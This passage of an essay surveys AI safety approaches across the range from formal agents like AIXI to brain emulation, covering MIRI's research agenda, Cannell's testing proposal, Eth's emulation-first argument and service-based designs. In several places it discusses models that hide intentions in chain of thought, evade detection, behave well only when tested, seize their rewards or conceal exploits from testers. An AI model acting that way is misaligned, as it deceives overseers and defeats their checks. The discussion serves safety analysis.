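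Engineers also work under different constraints. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A data centre can use millions of times as much power, and its chips run millions of times faster. Cannell accepted that an AI wouldn't need to reproduce the brain's circuits exactly, because faster components favour smaller circuits that take more steps in sequence. His argument is therefore stronger evidence that practical AI will learn in a broadly brain-like way than that its circuits will be arranged like the brain's. It is even weaker evidence about an AI's motives, because cruel and kind people have equally energy-efficient brains.

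Another reader objected that human upbringing isn't reliable even for humans. They estimated that 2 to 5% of children don't turn out well, and thought that sociopaths must differ from other people by only a few genes. Cannell replied that civilisation survives despite sociopaths, and that developers could test AIs in simulated worlds and copy only the good ones.

Testing would reduce the risk of choosing a bad design, but copying would spread any remaining fault to every agent. Suppose 4% of designs are bad and the tests reject 90% of these while passing every good design. About 0.4% of the designs that pass will be bad. In a human population, that failure rate would mean a few bad people among many good ones. But if a developer picks one approved design and makes a million copies, there is about a 0.4% chance that all million agents will be bad. Civilisation's experience with sociopaths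 is a poor guide to that outcome, because they have been outnumbered and no more capable than their neighbours.

### Whether the middle could be worse than both ends

Neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's structure or algorithms, might combine the disadvantages of both ends. It might be too complicated for anyone to prove how it will behave, as one can with a formal agent, and too different from a person to have human values.

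Whether a design lacks both safeguards depends on how quickly each one weakens. Let d be the share of a design that comes from the brain. If proofs work only when d is below 0.1 and human values appear only when it is above 0.9, every design in between lacks both. If proofs work up to 0.6 and human values appear from 0.4, every design has at least one safeguard, and those from 0.4 to 0.6 have both.

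Designs in between would be worse only if copying part of a brain transferred its abilities before its values. This is plausible if, as Byrnes thinks, the cortex does most of the learning while innate circuits elsewhere produce social drives. A team could copy the cortex's learning algorithm and leave out the circuits for compassion because nobody understood them. It might also copy the wrong drives, such as envy without compassion. Adding more of the brain could then make the AI more dangerous for a while.

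Yudkowsky warned in 2002 about leaving things out of a human-like design. He noted that one brain region seems to be only for recognising faces but may also help people become experts at telling other kinds of objects apart, so a designer who omitted it could lose more than expected. Ordinary vision tests would probably reveal this loss, but a lack of compassion might stay hidden until the AI could gain something by hurting people.

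The comparison also assumes that the two ends are safe, but either could be dangerous. A proof can show that an agent is unsafe, as when Ring and Orseau proved that some AIXI-like agents would seize control of their rewards. AIXI's guarantees are mostly about prediction and reward, and its computable approximations keep only some of them. An emulation would have one person's values, and Armstrong's survey of human motives includes those of serial killers as well as saints. Neuromorphic AI could easily be worse than a formal agent with the right goal or an emulation of a kind and sensible person, but it isn't obviously worse than the formal agents and emulations that people would actually make.

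Designs in the middle could also have safeguards that the ends lack. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, and partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Such training could have encouraged the model to hide its intentions there. AIXI has no such text, and reading an emulation's thoughts would require an understanding of the brain that its makers might not have. The makers of a neuromorphic AI could try to have it reason in words, though they would need to check that the words matched what it did.

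This safeguard may not last. METR warned that if future models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave well. It thinks outsiders can't tell which has happened by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

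## How the idea steers the choice of research

Some researchers have cited AIXI, brain emulation or the designs between them when explaining their choice of research. Critics claim that the influence is wider, based on which topics a field studies or neglects. The researchers' own explanations are stronger evidence, because a field can neglect a topic for many reasons.

### What unlimited computation leaves unsolved

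In *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained how its small research team chose problems. The team asked what it would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler, for example given vast computing power and a very simple goal. Of the problems this turned up, it kept those that it could attack with mathematics, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people would have to solve before they could safely leave the rest to a machine.

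Soares's example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method doesn't help here. Its hypotheses are programs, and it uses only the observations and rewards they would output, not what happens inside them. An agent whose goal was diamond itself would have to find the carbon atoms in its world model and count those bonded to four others. It would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program for a computer of any size.

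Soares compared this work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No practical program does this, but Shannon gave programmers something to approximate. *MIRI's Approach* adds that the founders of the AI company DeepMind named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on AGI. MIRI responded to AIXI by looking for the theory that was still missing.

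*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, lists the problems MIRI chose. They include realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements one hasn't had time to prove) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason reliably about agents more capable than itself). An agent with unlimited time would have little need for a theory of logical uncertainty, so the agenda was not only a study of AIXI.

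### The argument over where to look

Jacob Cannell objected in the comments on Soares's post that assuming a lot of computing power might make the problem harder. He argued that a theorist who assumes it is tempted to imagine an agent that predicts the far future in detail, and then to define a utility function over that whole future. Children, by contrast, start with a small model of the world, and their values grow along with it. Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power doesn't have to use it.

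Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, answered that the assumption could still "direct your attention towards wrong parts of the search space". His example was the diamond problem. AIXI can derive every prediction from a single model of the smallest particles. A real agent that runs a greenhouse would need a rough model of air temperature for the vents and a chemical model for the fertiliser, and would switch between them as needed. The problem is then how to match "carbon" in one model to the right arrangement of particles in another while keeping the agent's goal on the same thing, rather than what to do if a single true model turns out not to contain carbon atoms. Sotala expected AI developers to solve this even if they cared nothing about safety, because no AGI could work without a solution.

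Language models partly support his view. They can discuss a diamond as a jewel, a crystal or a collection of electrons, even though nobody worked out a theory of multi-level models first. But recognising diamond at every level is different from having it as a goal, and developers still can't write a goal into a language model in terms of the model's own concepts. That was the part of the problem that mattered most to Soares.

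Soares also defended his approach with an example from the history of AI. The expert systems of the 1970s applied many improvised rules to databases of facts. Their makers could have concluded that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others developed graphical models, which represent how facts depend on each other and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. If drought and disease can each make plants wilt, a graphical model can infer from dry soil that a wilting plant is less likely to be diseased, without a special rule for that case. Soares thought AI still lacked several tools this important.

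Cannell disputed this history. He recalled that graphical models quickly replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while improvised systems dominated robotics, speech recognition and computer vision for decades until neural networks replaced them. He listed Go programs among the remaining exceptions, and within a year DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo relied on neural networks, but also on a tree search that people had designed and understood, so the example only partly supports Cannell's view.

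Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected a clear explanation of the algorithm, and asked whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say that it was just a big neural network trained for a long time. Cannell expected future programmers to understand their circuits in detail. Of these answers, the big neural network, which Soares doubted, is the closest to how developers build language models today. David Krueger, another participant, pointed out that researchers understood the methods for training networks much better than the resulting networks.

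Soares's forecast about methods has therefore held up poorly so far, but his warning that much of the risk would come from people building systems they don't fully understand looks sound, since developers now do this routinely. Another commenter had dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI built from deep neural networks was imminent, claiming that nobody sincerely believed it. In 2025, a reader called this remark "deeply ironic".

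### Safety by proof or by testing

Cannell asked whether a general theory of safe AI would provide guarantees for artificial brains and, if not, which kinds of AI it would cover. Soares did not answer in the thread. His post had excluded emulations but also claimed that solutions to MIRI's problems would help with AI software of any architecture. It is unclear what this implies for an AI that runs algorithms learned from the brain. If Cannell was right that efficient AI would resemble the brain, such an AI was the most important case.

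Cannell preferred his plan of testing AIs in simulated worlds and copying the safest. One objection was that an AI that depends on its makers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. If a trustworthy AI passes every test and an untrustworthy one has a 5% chance of failing each, passing 100 tests multiplies the odds that an AI is trustworthy by about 170. But if the untrustworthy AI knows it is being tested and always behaves well, 100 passes leave the odds unchanged. Cannell therefore wanted to hide the simulation from the AIs.

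A third approach in the thread starts from limited resources and still aims for proofs. It builds on a theory called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Suppose a learner picks one of N rules and finds one that fits all its examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases if the number of examples is at least

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

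With 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, and with δ and ε both at 1%, this comes to about 7,400 examples. The commenter who suggested this approach hoped for similar theorems about how an agent's caution should grow with its computing power.

The formula assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. An AI that gains new abilities will face choices unlike any in its training, so the guarantee stops holding when people most need it. Another reader added that the basic theory covers only learning from labelled examples and leaves out how learning unfolds over time. These are serious gaps, but the approach shows that a theorist can seek guarantees without assuming unlimited computation.

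### What happened to the agenda

MIRI's approach had influential doubters from early on. Soares acknowledged on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, thought the agent foundations agenda was unlikely to help make AI safe. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* calls the field's goal so far-fetched that no progress in the field makes it feel closer. It concedes that nobody has proved the goal impossible, and proposes looking for such a proof.

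In 2024 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations researchers left to work independently. Formal research on agents has continued elsewhere. Reflective oracles, which came out of MIRI, are central to the papers on embedded agents that Meulemans, Wyeth, Hutter and their colleagues published in 2025. These papers solve some of the theoretical problems MIRI posed, but they have not yet given developers a way to control a language model.

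This record isn't enough to show whether unlimited computation was the wrong assumption, because MIRI had only three researchers in 2015 and the problems may simply be hard. A better test is to compare it with other simplifications. *MIRI’s Approach* says that other researchers preferred to assume a reliable way of predicting human behaviour and ask how to build a safe AI from it. Language models now give developers something like this, although the predictions are far from reliable. With hindsight, that assumption was a better guide to the AI that arrived first, which supports Sotala's point that the choice of simplification affects which problems people notice.

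Critics have also tried to measure AIXI's influence. In the thread under Soares's post, Cannell reported that a search for AIXI found one result on Reddit's machine learning forum and a great many on LessWrong. This is evidence that the two communities had different interests, but not that AIXI caused LessWrong's priorities, since people already worried about powerful optimisers would naturally find AIXI interesting. Soares's statement of how he chose problems is much better evidence of influence, though only on MIRI.

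### The case for emulation first

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the physicist Daniel Eth draws the range as a graph and uses it to recommend research. He compares AI built from scratch, neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation, plotting expected safety against similarity to a human brain. The curve is J-shaped, with emulation at the top and neuromorphic AI at the bottom because it would lack the safeguards of the other two. The curve illustrates Eth's argument and isn't based on measurements.

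Besides values, Eth considers how well each kind of AI tolerates small mistakes, how easily people could screen it for danger and how quickly it could take over. Emulation does well on all three. Brains usually survive small disturbances, and psychologists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies. A new emulation would also join a world where 7 billion people already had human-level intelligence and none had taken over.

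Nick Bostrom had argued that developing emulation first would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one, and that this was a reason to prefer AI from scratch. He expected AI from scratch to eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so people would have to face its arrival sooner or later. Eth replies that emulations of careful, ethical people would make the second transition less dangerous.

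Suppose AI from scratch has a 30% chance of ending in disaster if ordinary people build it, but a 20% chance if emulations build it. If emulation itself has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, the combined risk of building emulations first is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%, so that is the better route. But suppose that trying for emulation sometimes produces neuromorphic AI instead, which has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If this happens more than about 23% of the time, trying for emulation is riskier than building AI from scratch. Eth favours speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make it more likely that neuromorphic AI comes first.

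Eth's case depends heavily on how capable emulations would be. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that they might typically think 1,000 times as fast as people, which would let one do a year's thinking in under nine hours. That speed would help them with safety research, but it also weakens the comparison with 7 billion people, who can't think that fast or copy themselves. Hanson also expects markets to select emulations for profit. Eth admits that this could undo the advantage of starting with ethical people, and that fierce competition could lead firms to neglect safety.

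### Probes and the order of arrival

Eth recommended developing nanoscale neural probes, devices that could record activity inside the cells of a living brain. He doubted that emulation was possible without them, because electron microscopy shows a dead brain's structure but not its activity, and much of a neuron's processing happens at scales smaller than the cell. Neuromorphic AI would need the probes less, because general principles could be enough to build it.

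The probes might also speed up neuromorphic AI, but Eth thought they could still reduce the chance that it arrives first. Suppose neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive in 30 years, emulation in 32 and AI from scratch in 45. If the probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation arrives first, after 26 years. The argument fails if emulation gains less or AI from scratch is closer. If AI from scratch is due in 28 years and the probes bring neuromorphic AI and emulation forward by three years each, neuromorphic AI arrives first, after 27 years, whereas AI from scratch would have arrived first without the probes.

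AI built from scratch has advanced much faster than emulation since Eth wrote. Emulation could now come first only if other AI slowed greatly or brain research sped up enormously. Language models also don't fit well on Eth's graph, because they have learned a good deal about human values without resembling a brain. Similarity to a brain is therefore a poor measure of how humanlike an AI's behaviour will be.

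Eth's paper shows how a view of the range of agent designs can lead to a research priority, but I know of no evidence that it changed what anyone funded.

 The US government's BRAIN Initiative, which Eth mentions as a supporter of such tools, had begun years earlier.

### The danger of partial success

Critics of emulation research accept the same ordering of risks but make the opposite recommendation. They argue that researchers will work out how particular neurons, circuits and learning rules operate before they can copy a whole brain, and that AI developers can use each of these discoveries without copying anyone's values. If a useful neuromorphic AI needs five such discoveries, an emulation needs ten, and researchers make one a year, AI developers will have what they need five years before anyone can make an emulation. Soares gave a similar reason for leaving emulation out of MIRI's work.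 He thought someone would probably reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and use them in other software before anyone built an emulation.

The shortcuts that would make emulation easier add to the danger. A team that doesn't know how a neuron's connections change over a day could train an artificial network to fill the gap. The resulting model might behave like the original person for half a minute, but learn from experience in ways that no human does. More training would improve its abilities even if it didn't make the model more like the person. Secrecy might keep partial results away from AI developers, but a project this large would take many people many years, so leaks would be likely.

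One reply is that some brain research carries much less of this risk. A wiring diagram doesn't by itself reveal how the brain learns, and it could help explain the innate social drives that interest Byrnes. A funder who accepted both his view and the critics' could pay for studies of the hypothalamus and brainstem before studies of how the cortex learns, which would give researchers a chance to understand the safeguards before the abilities.

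Another reply is that AI has so far gained little from attempts to copy brains. This is weak reassurance, because the critics worry about what researchers will know when they are close to emulating a human brain, and nobody is close yet. If AI built from scratch arrives long before then, partial emulations will add little danger, but full emulation will come too late to help.

### Designs that the picture leaves out

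Both ends of the range are single agents, so anyone who pictures AI this way may overlook systems that aren't. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services proposal describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task. In a greenhouse, one service might forecast the weather, another might propose a schedule for the vents, and a third might check the schedule for mistakes before a person approves it. Together, such services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services, without any of them pursuing a long-term goal.

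The collection has no obvious place between AIXI and an emulation, because its makers could build the forecaster on context trees, the planner on a language model and the checker on an emulated expert. Its safety would depend more on what each part could do without permission than on where each part came from. Researchers who took this view would study how to limit tasks, check results and keep people in charge of important decisions.

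The main doubt about Drexler's proposal is whether the services would stay separate. An owner who got tired of approving schedules could let the planner operate the vents directly, then train all the services together to maximise the tomato harvest. This would turn a set of tools into an agent with a goal. Developers increasingly train language-model agents on the final result of a whole task, which is a step in this direction.

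Some systems also have no stable goal. A network trained only to predict text will continue a saint's diary and a murderer's confession equally well, without pursuing any one goal across both. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue that the concept of an agent has narrowed AI research. They note that broad definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. In their view, words such as "belief" and "goal" add nothing precise to a mathematical description of a neural network, and may lead researchers to try to engineer vague mental states. They would rather study world models, distributed systems and computation by physical materials.

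Describing a system in terms of goals can predict behaviour that a list of matrix multiplications would obscure, although calling the system an agent doesn't explain how it works. If a model conceals its exploits from its testers, they have good reason to ask what it is trying to achieve, even if the answer is only approximate.

Gardner and Baulin support their argument with a map of the research literature, in which they find a persistent gap between theoretical criticism and practical work. The gap is evidence that theorists and engineers pay attention to different things, but the concept of an agent may not have caused it. Engineers may ignore the critics because agents are selling well, or because the alternatives don't work yet. Researchers could test the concept's influence by giving similar teams the same safety problem, describing the system to some as an agent and to others as a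 set of services, and comparing the solutions they propose.

Groups of agents are missing from the range too, and a group can be dangerous even if its members rarely are. Suppose each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of approving a harmful command. If one approval is enough, the command has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of going ahead. If a majority must approve, the chance is practically zero. The agents are the same in both cases, so studying them one at a time would not reveal the difference. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, in which case a majority vote would protect people much less than this calculation suggests.
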